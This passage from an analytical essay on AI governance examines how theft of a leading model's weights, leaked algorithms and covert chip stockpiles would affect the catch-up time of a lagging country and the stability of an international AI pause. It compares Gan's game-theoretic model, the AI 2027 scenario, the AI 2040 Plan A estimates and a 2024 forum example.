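If the follower steals the leader's best model, it catches up without any research, in the time it needs to get the model running. If that takes a month, deterrence requires 0.38 findings a month, about seven times the rate either country would pay for. Gan's pause forbids adopting better models as well as developing them, so using the stolen model would be a breach, but inspectors looking for training runs could easily miss it.

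Stealing other secrets helps a follower more gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights might still erase much of a leader's lead. A steady leak of algorithms would raise δ. By the simple formula for T, doubling δ cuts the catch-up time from 12.0 months to about 8.2, almost exactly as much as halving the gap does. The leader can stop such a leak partway through, but a stolen model gives the follower its whole benefit at once.

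### The wait after drawing level

Gan treats being overtaken as a loss in itself, for instance because a country could use a temporary lead before the other recovers. If an agreement is instead meant to keep everyone below some dangerous capability, the follower has to reach the leader's frozen level and then advance from there to the dangerous one. A theft eliminates only the time needed for the first step.

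The formula for τ gives the second wait for a country with the leader's compute. Dividing the term after the 1 by κ extends the formula to a follower with less compute. In the main example κ is 0.131, so at equal capability the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. The next table, again an extension of Gan's model, assumes that the dangerous level is 12 months of full-speed progress beyond the leader's level.

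| | Follower in the main example | Follower with the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the leader's level, no theft | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Time to reach the dangerous level, no theft | 39.2 | 14.4 |
| Time to reach the dangerous level after stealing the leader's best model | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Saved on the way to the dangerous level | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The theft removes the first wait but barely changes when the follower reaches the dangerous level. As in the earlier calculation for growing chip stocks, the follower would have quickly done the work that the theft saved, using its larger stock late in the third year.

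In one paper's model, a follower that breaks out of a 36-month pause on the first day overtakes the waiting leader in month 12. When the pause ends, the leader restarts with its accumulated chips and still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6. Stealing the leader's best model on the first day would not reverse that order, because the follower's own research would take 46.9 months to reach the top.

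*AI breakout time* (2026) proposes a minimum breakout time of two to three years, which applies to the second wait. With the leader's model, the follower in the main example would need 37.3 months at the start of the pause. Chip growth would bring that below three years within two months and below two years by month 16. A thief with as much compute as the leader would need 12 months even at the start. These times are somewhat too short for a thief who has only the weights, because Gan uses one index for everything a country can do. A follower at the leader's level therefore also has the leader's training recipe, which a stolen file doesn't contain.

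### Which assumptions carry the results

Most of Gan's sensitivity tests move the last date on which the agreement holds by months, and a few rule it out altogether.

| Change from the main example | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
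| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research is 0.27 of the leader's | 8.0 |
| The follower's own research is 0.42 of the leader's | 2.5 |

(Month 31.8 is as late as the game can run, because after that the scheduled end of the 36-month pause comes before the follower could catch up.)

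The cost of monitoring matters most, and Gan chose it for illustration. Gan also writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are therefore useful for comparing one set of terms with another, but negotiators can't use them to predict how long a real agreement would last. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust. It holds in every test where there is a window to begin with, and it requires only that chips keep arriving while the models stay the same. If the agreement also froze chip stocks, the window would stop shrinking.

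The last date depends on how fast compute grows and how much it speeds up AI progress. Refitting Gan's model to the nine-month doubling time for newly sold chips in Epoch AI's *AI chips* moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 27. But the returns to compute may be higher than Gan assumes. Under Gan's exponent, ten times the compute makes the most dangerous phase of AI progress 3.2 times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan for an international pause, uses the project's own estimate of about five times as fast. With that estimate and Gan's six-month doubling, the last date comes at about month 14.

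According to the same critique, a long pause shortens the second wait. Under the plan, compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033, so a phase that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement broke down then. Forethought, a research organization, argues that even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could then be fatal. At that point, neither wait would give governments enough time to act, with or without a theft.

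The assumption that the follower's own research is weak fits the United States and China least well. In the main example, the follower does only as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. By the estimates given earlier, America's chip stock is seven to twelve times China's, which with Gan's exponent puts Chinese research at 0.29 to 0.38 of the American speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. The American share was 72 percent, which puts Chinese research at about 0.26 of the American speed. All of these values fall near or between the last two rows of the table, so an agreement on Gan's other terms would last between two and a half and eight months. More research capacity also shortens the wait after a theft.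 At a third of the leader's speed, the follower would take 24 months instead of 37 to get from the stolen model to the dangerous level.

A stolen model can break an agreement even when the follower learns nothing from the leader. Gan calculates that without this diffusion, an agreement can start only if the follower lags by at least 11.6 months if it has the leader's compute, 7.3 months if it has half, or 4.9 months if it has a quarter. China's average lag of seven months meets only the last of these thresholds. A country with a quarter of the leader's compute would fall below its threshold if it stole a model less than 4.9 months behind the leader's.

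Finally, the threat to restart has to be credible. Gan's catastrophe risks range from 10 to 40 percent, but in the scenario behind the model, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, the threat is credible at once, but countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for the monitoring almost immediately.

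## Estimates from scenarios of theft and covert projects

Gan took the lag and the speed of research from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who had already written a detailed theft scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake human researchers by the end of 2027. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in February 2027. The leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional, to avoid singling out real companies.

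### Six months behind, then two

In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China has 3 million H100e, or 12 percent of the world's AI compute. It doubled its stock in a year by adding 800,000 H100e of Huawei chips, 450,000 of smuggled chips and 250,000 of legal imports. The government begins merging the country's AI companies into one project, which soon gets nearly half of China's compute.

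Most of this has held up. China's actual stock in the autumn of 2026 was probably between 2.6 and 4.2 million H100e, and in July CAISI found that a leading Chinese model was six months behind. The predicted merger has not happened, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are still separate companies with competing models.

In the scenario, China's leaders expect to get only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. In mid-2026 they could take Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly half, or wait for a better model and risk failing. They wait and steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. By then DeepCent has about 2 million H100e at its main site, and OpenBrain has twice as much compute. DeepCent takes about a month to get its mixture of chips working nearly as efficiently as American ones,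 and the stolen model does much of that work.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August 2027. DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent's research runs at half OpenBrain's pace, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute mainly to its shortage of chips.

The four-month gain roughly agrees with a calculation from chip stocks. At the speed and utilization used in the earlier example, 2 million H100e perform 2.1×10^27 FLOP a month. OpenBrain's data centers can train a model with 10^28 FLOP. If Agent-2 took that much, DeepCent would need 4.8 months to reproduce it with OpenBrain's recipe. It would need more than 14 months with a recipe a third as efficient, but 4.8 months is the better comparison because Chinese spies in the scenario have been collecting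 OpenBrain's algorithms for years.

The drop from six months to two is also misleading because DeepCent falls further behind in effective compute over the same period. In mid-2026 of the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. At the older trends, a six-month lag then corresponds to about 4.4 times the effective compute. The speed-up reaches tenfold by June 2027 and 25-fold by August. Two months at those speeds contain 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the two-month lag corresponds to between 7 and 97 times the effective compute. The upper figure is probably too high, because research at such speeds would quickly run into diminishing returns, but even the lower one is larger than the 4.4-fold gap of mid-2026.

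### Why compute decides the outcome in the scenario

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. AI Futures Project's reply, *Why America Wins*, relies almost entirely on chips. It estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and expects these shares to last through 2027. But American chips are spread over many companies, and the leading one would have only 15 to 20 percent of the world total, while a merged Chinese project could have 10 percent. The leading American project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese one, even though the United States has five times as many as China. *Why America Wins* expects China to stay three to six months behind through 2028.

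The growth trends used earlier give a similar answer. An advantage of 1.5 to 2 times takes 2.0 to 3.4 months to close if compute and algorithms both grow at the older rates, and 3.4 to 5.9 months if only compute does. The forecast is therefore reasonable if the merger happens and the shares are right. The national gap now looks wider than fivefold. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, used a tenfold figure in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, and the estimates for autumn 2026 range from sevenfold to twelvefold. A merged Chinese project would then have less than 10 percent of the world's compute, and a stolen model would do less to keep it close to the leader.

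The paper gives three reasons why Chinese researchers could not make up for the missing chips. First, algorithmic ideas leak so easily between companies and countries that neither side keeps a large advantage for long. Second, where there is a gap, the United States is probably ahead. Third, researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the paper's model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, each as good as the best alive, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would barely matter.

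That last argument also explains why the stolen model is not enough. Agent-2 gives DeepCent a very large number of automated researchers, but they share half as many chips as OpenBrain's do. If speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, half the chips give 71 percent of the speed. The AI Futures Project has since estimated that ten times the compute makes the most dangerous phase of progress about five times as fast, which implies 62 percent of the speed with half the chips. The scenario's figure is lower, at 50 percent, and OpenBrain's better AI may account for the rest of the difference. In August, OpenBrain's models speed up research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold.

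The argument weakens over time. The authors expect China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. They agree that China would be in a strong position if AI did not start to accelerate its own development until the 2030s.

Notes added to the web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* report that a model update in July 2025 made the median date for a "superhuman coder" a year and a half later. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of the best programmer at an AI company, faster and more cheaply. A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 was the most likely single year when the scenario came out, but that its authors' medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030. A theft in 2030 or after would give the weights to a country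 with many more chips of its own, so the scenario's two-month lag is weak evidence about the effect of such a theft.

### Why there is no second theft

After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain sharply limits how much data can leave its data centers. Its next model, Agent-3, is about 10 terabytes, and copying it out would now take more than three months. One of the scenario's authors later said it stops at a single theft mainly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another much harder and slower, and because China was only two to three months behind and so had little to gain. The author also called the decision a toss-up and thought it very plausible that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too.

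A model that takes three months to copy is three months old when it arrives, so it is useless to a rival that is two months behind. But if the file were a third as large, the copy could arrive after one month and cut the lag from two months to one. At the scenario's speeds, that month is worth 10 to 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Theft can therefore still help a rival that is only slightly behind when AI is improving this fast. Gan's model supports the same conclusion, since in that model the last month of lag takes the longest to close.

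A researcher who commented on the draft has since argued that limits on outgoing data offer less protection, because developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and distillation may compress a model's abilities further than people expected. The researcher now guesses that China would have stolen the results of OpenBrain's post-training again, and probably the full weights as well. Another reader thought it naive to assume that China could take a model only once or twice, and pointed out that China could also train on the model's answers. Chinese developers have since used this kind of distillation on a large scale.

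In the supporting study *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects both countries to need about 12 months to improve their security from stopping criminal gangs to stopping the most capable states, even as a top government priority. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Algorithms stay exposed for longer than weights. In the forecast, one compromised employee keeps passing secrets to China until August 2027, so DeepCent knows the design of Agent-3 without having its weights.

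In the scenario, monitoring software detects the transfer the same morning, while Dean allows the American government up to a month to discover the theft. This difference matters little in a race, but under an agreement the violator would have a head start that nobody was accounting for throughout that month.

### A covert project with half a million chips

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a scenario. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. Dean estimated how much progress would leak under this slowdown plan. The group gives something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan.

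Under Plan A, inspectors find existing chips and move them to licensed data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of chips, because most sit in data centers too large to hide and sales records lead to many of the others. The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, Dean gives the median as roughly 0.5 percent.

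The scenario itself assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's total of about 200 million. The median share would give it a million. Readers of the supplement also found a median of 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that inspectors discover the project.

Smuggling into China gives a rough check on these shares. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3.3 percent of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and its low estimate of 290,000 is about 1.5 percent. Both are above the top of the supplement's interval. The comparison makes the plan look worse than it should in one respect, because smugglers faced weak enforcement and did not have to hide their chips from inspectors inside China. But the smuggled chips are already in China, so inspectors would have to find them without complete sales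 records.

#### How slowly it would move

In this scenario, a covert project would probably progress slowly because it has so few chips. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would go to AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. But its research would be less than 200 times slower, because compute has diminishing returns.

*AI 2027* offers a way to convert this into years. In that scenario, OpenBrain takes nine months, from March to December 2027, to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, using a fifth of the world's chips (40 million H100e here). The table shows how long a covert project would take to make the same progress if it started with an equally good model and its chip stock never grew.

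| Share of world compute diverted | Chip stock | Time if speed rises with the square root of compute | Time if ten times the compute gives five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 H100e | 10.6 years | 30 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 6.7 years | 16 years |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 4.7 years | 9.9 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |

The right-hand column uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate. With 500,000 chips, it supports the expectation of slow progress, because the project would still be six years short when the slowdown ended. A project with the median share would finish at about the same time as the slowdown, and one at the top of the interval would finish in less than half that time. All these times depend on the nine-month figure, which is uncertain, and the authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than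 they described.

The table also assumes that the project has a leading model from the start. If training runs kept growing 4.3-fold a year from Grok 4, they would reach about 8×10^28 FLOP by the start of 2029. With the leaders' recipe, 500,000 H100e would need nearly 13 years to train such a model at the earlier example's speed, or five years with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. A project this small therefore needs weights that someone else has trained. It could steal them, or a government could keep a copy of the best model its own companies had when the deal began.

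#### Chips instead of algorithms

This is partly a result of the plan's design. Under the plan, AI keeps improving during the slowdown, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. Most of the improvement is meant to come from more chips, because inspectors can watch and guard chips, while better algorithms would reach a covert project. More compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, which Dean calls paying a safety tax. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers find a way for models to go on learning after release. Companies have to publish their methods, so people all over the world quickly learn of it, as would any covert project.

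The choice matters a great deal to a project without stolen weights. Suppose the leading models' effective compute grows 100-fold during the slowdown and 67 percent of algorithmic progress leaks, which is Dean's figure for full transparency. The leak alone would make the covert project's recipe about 22 times as efficient if all the growth came from algorithms, but would not help the project if all the growth came from chips.

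A thief who steals the newest weights gets the full 100-fold growth in effective compute, whether it came from algorithms or chips. This puts the thief ahead of a project that relies on leaks by a factor of 4.6 if the growth came from algorithms and 100 if it came from chips. The plan's safety therefore depends heavily on keeping the weights secure.

Growth through chips also leaves more compute for everyone if the deal collapses. Forethought notes that the roughly 100-fold increase by 2033 would be followed by a similar one by 2040. To limit this, the plan would place new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips so close to the other, so each would destroy its own when it left the deal, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. A thief who kept a copy of stolen weights could still run it on whatever chips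 remained.

#### Dean's odds and the authors' doubts

Dean estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets far enough to force the other countries to act. The plan gives a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or degrades badly within ten years. Dean regards breakdown as the larger danger, because it is much more likely and its consequences are only slightly less bad.

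The 20 percent allows for the possibility that neither country attempts a serious covert project, which Dean thinks may be quite likely. If the chance of an attempt were 50 percent, the risk from an actual project would be about 40 percent. That is hard to reconcile with a project that needs 16 years, but it fits the lower rows of the table, where the project has more chips, or a project that obtains a better model partway through.

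The team acknowledges that this modeling is uncertain. Its members had different intuitions while writing, and they list covert projects among the subjects that most need further research. They analyzed a possible American project less closely than a Chinese one, although Dean thinks the American one could divert a similar share. They are very confident that no covert project exists by 2040 in the scenario, because lie detectors and new ways of verifying AI work without exposing private data would have revealed it. Even without such technology, they think inspectors would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips, but they are less sure. They expect covert projects to be much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate AI research, and their scenario has it start about a year before that point.

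Critics mostly worry about a breakthrough that needs little compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the human brain at roughly 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the rated speed of one H100. If someone discovered how to train an AI as efficiently as a brain learns, half a million chips would be plenty, and the shares in the table would no longer matter. The paper argues that sudden improvements far below the frontier's scale have been rare, and that its plan gives no particular reason to expect more of them. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this, since the largest gains they found appeared mainly at large scale. Some readers also point out that chips fail, and a hidden project could not easily replace them.

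### Two rivals with the same weights

A 2024 forum discussion gives the clearest account of how a theft affects the victim's decisions. One participant imagined a leader with a model that can automate 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a better model and four more to train a superintelligent one. Its rival steals the weights but has a fifth of the leader's compute, so each step takes the rival 20 months. Without the weights, the rival would have needed about 18 months (80 percent interval 12 to 24) to match the leader's model.

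Neither side knows these numbers exactly. The leader thinks each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months. It knows less about the rival, and thinks each of the rival's steps could take 5 to 80 months. The participant concluded that the theft cuts the time the leader can count on from 17 months (12 to match the model and 5 for the next step) to 5.

This counts only one of the rival's two steps. With both, the leader can count on 22 months before the rival finishes without the theft and 10 months with it, while its own two steps could take up to 16. Without the theft, the leader can spend more than half its compute on safety research and still expect to finish first. After the theft, it can no longer rule out that the rival finishes first, although the rival would most likely need 40 months. This possibility creates more pressure to hurry than the 18 months the rival saves on average.

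The theft also makes the leader's forecast less precise in relative terms. Adding the ends of the intervals, which somewhat exaggerates the spread, gives a range of 22 to 184 months without the theft and 10 to 160 months with it, so the ratio of the longest wait to the shortest rises from about eight to 16. This is because the theft removes the rival's work to catch up, which the leader could forecast best, and leaves the part of the wait that the leader understands least. The rival may gain some certainty, since it can test the stolen model and see how far ahead the leader was.

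The 20-month figure is based on research speed being strictly proportional to the number of chips. With the square-root rule, the rival would need only 9 months per step and 18 for both, and with the AI Futures Project's estimate about 12 and 25. Either estimate makes the theft more threatening. But the example's 18-month gap is long compared with the seven months by which Chinese models trailed on average up to the start of 2026, so a theft now would probably save less time. The same participant argued that theft matters less if the last steps to a dangerous AI take a great deal of compute, and the table of covert projects supports this for a thief with very few chips.

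The next table sets these estimates beside the extension of Gan's model to a theft.

| Estimate | Starting gap | Chips assumed | What the follower obtains | Time gained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 6 months | About 2 million H100e, half the leader's compute | Agent-2's weights, plus leaked algorithms | 4 months | A month contains far more progress after the theft than before it |
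| 2024 forum example | 18 months (12 to 24) | A fifth of the leader's | Weights of a model that automates 90% of AI research | 18 months | Invented numbers, and time strictly proportional to chips |
| AI Futures Project's covert project | Depends on the model it holds when the deal begins | 500,000 H100e out of 200 million | Published algorithms, and weights only if security fails | 5 to 13 years if it gets a leading 2029 model, by dividing FLOP by chip speed | Little evidence on how many chips a state could hide |
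| Gan's model, extended to a theft | 6 months | Enough for 13% of the leader's research speed | The leader's best model | 12 months to draw level, about 2 to a level a year beyond | The 12 months are an input based on judgment |
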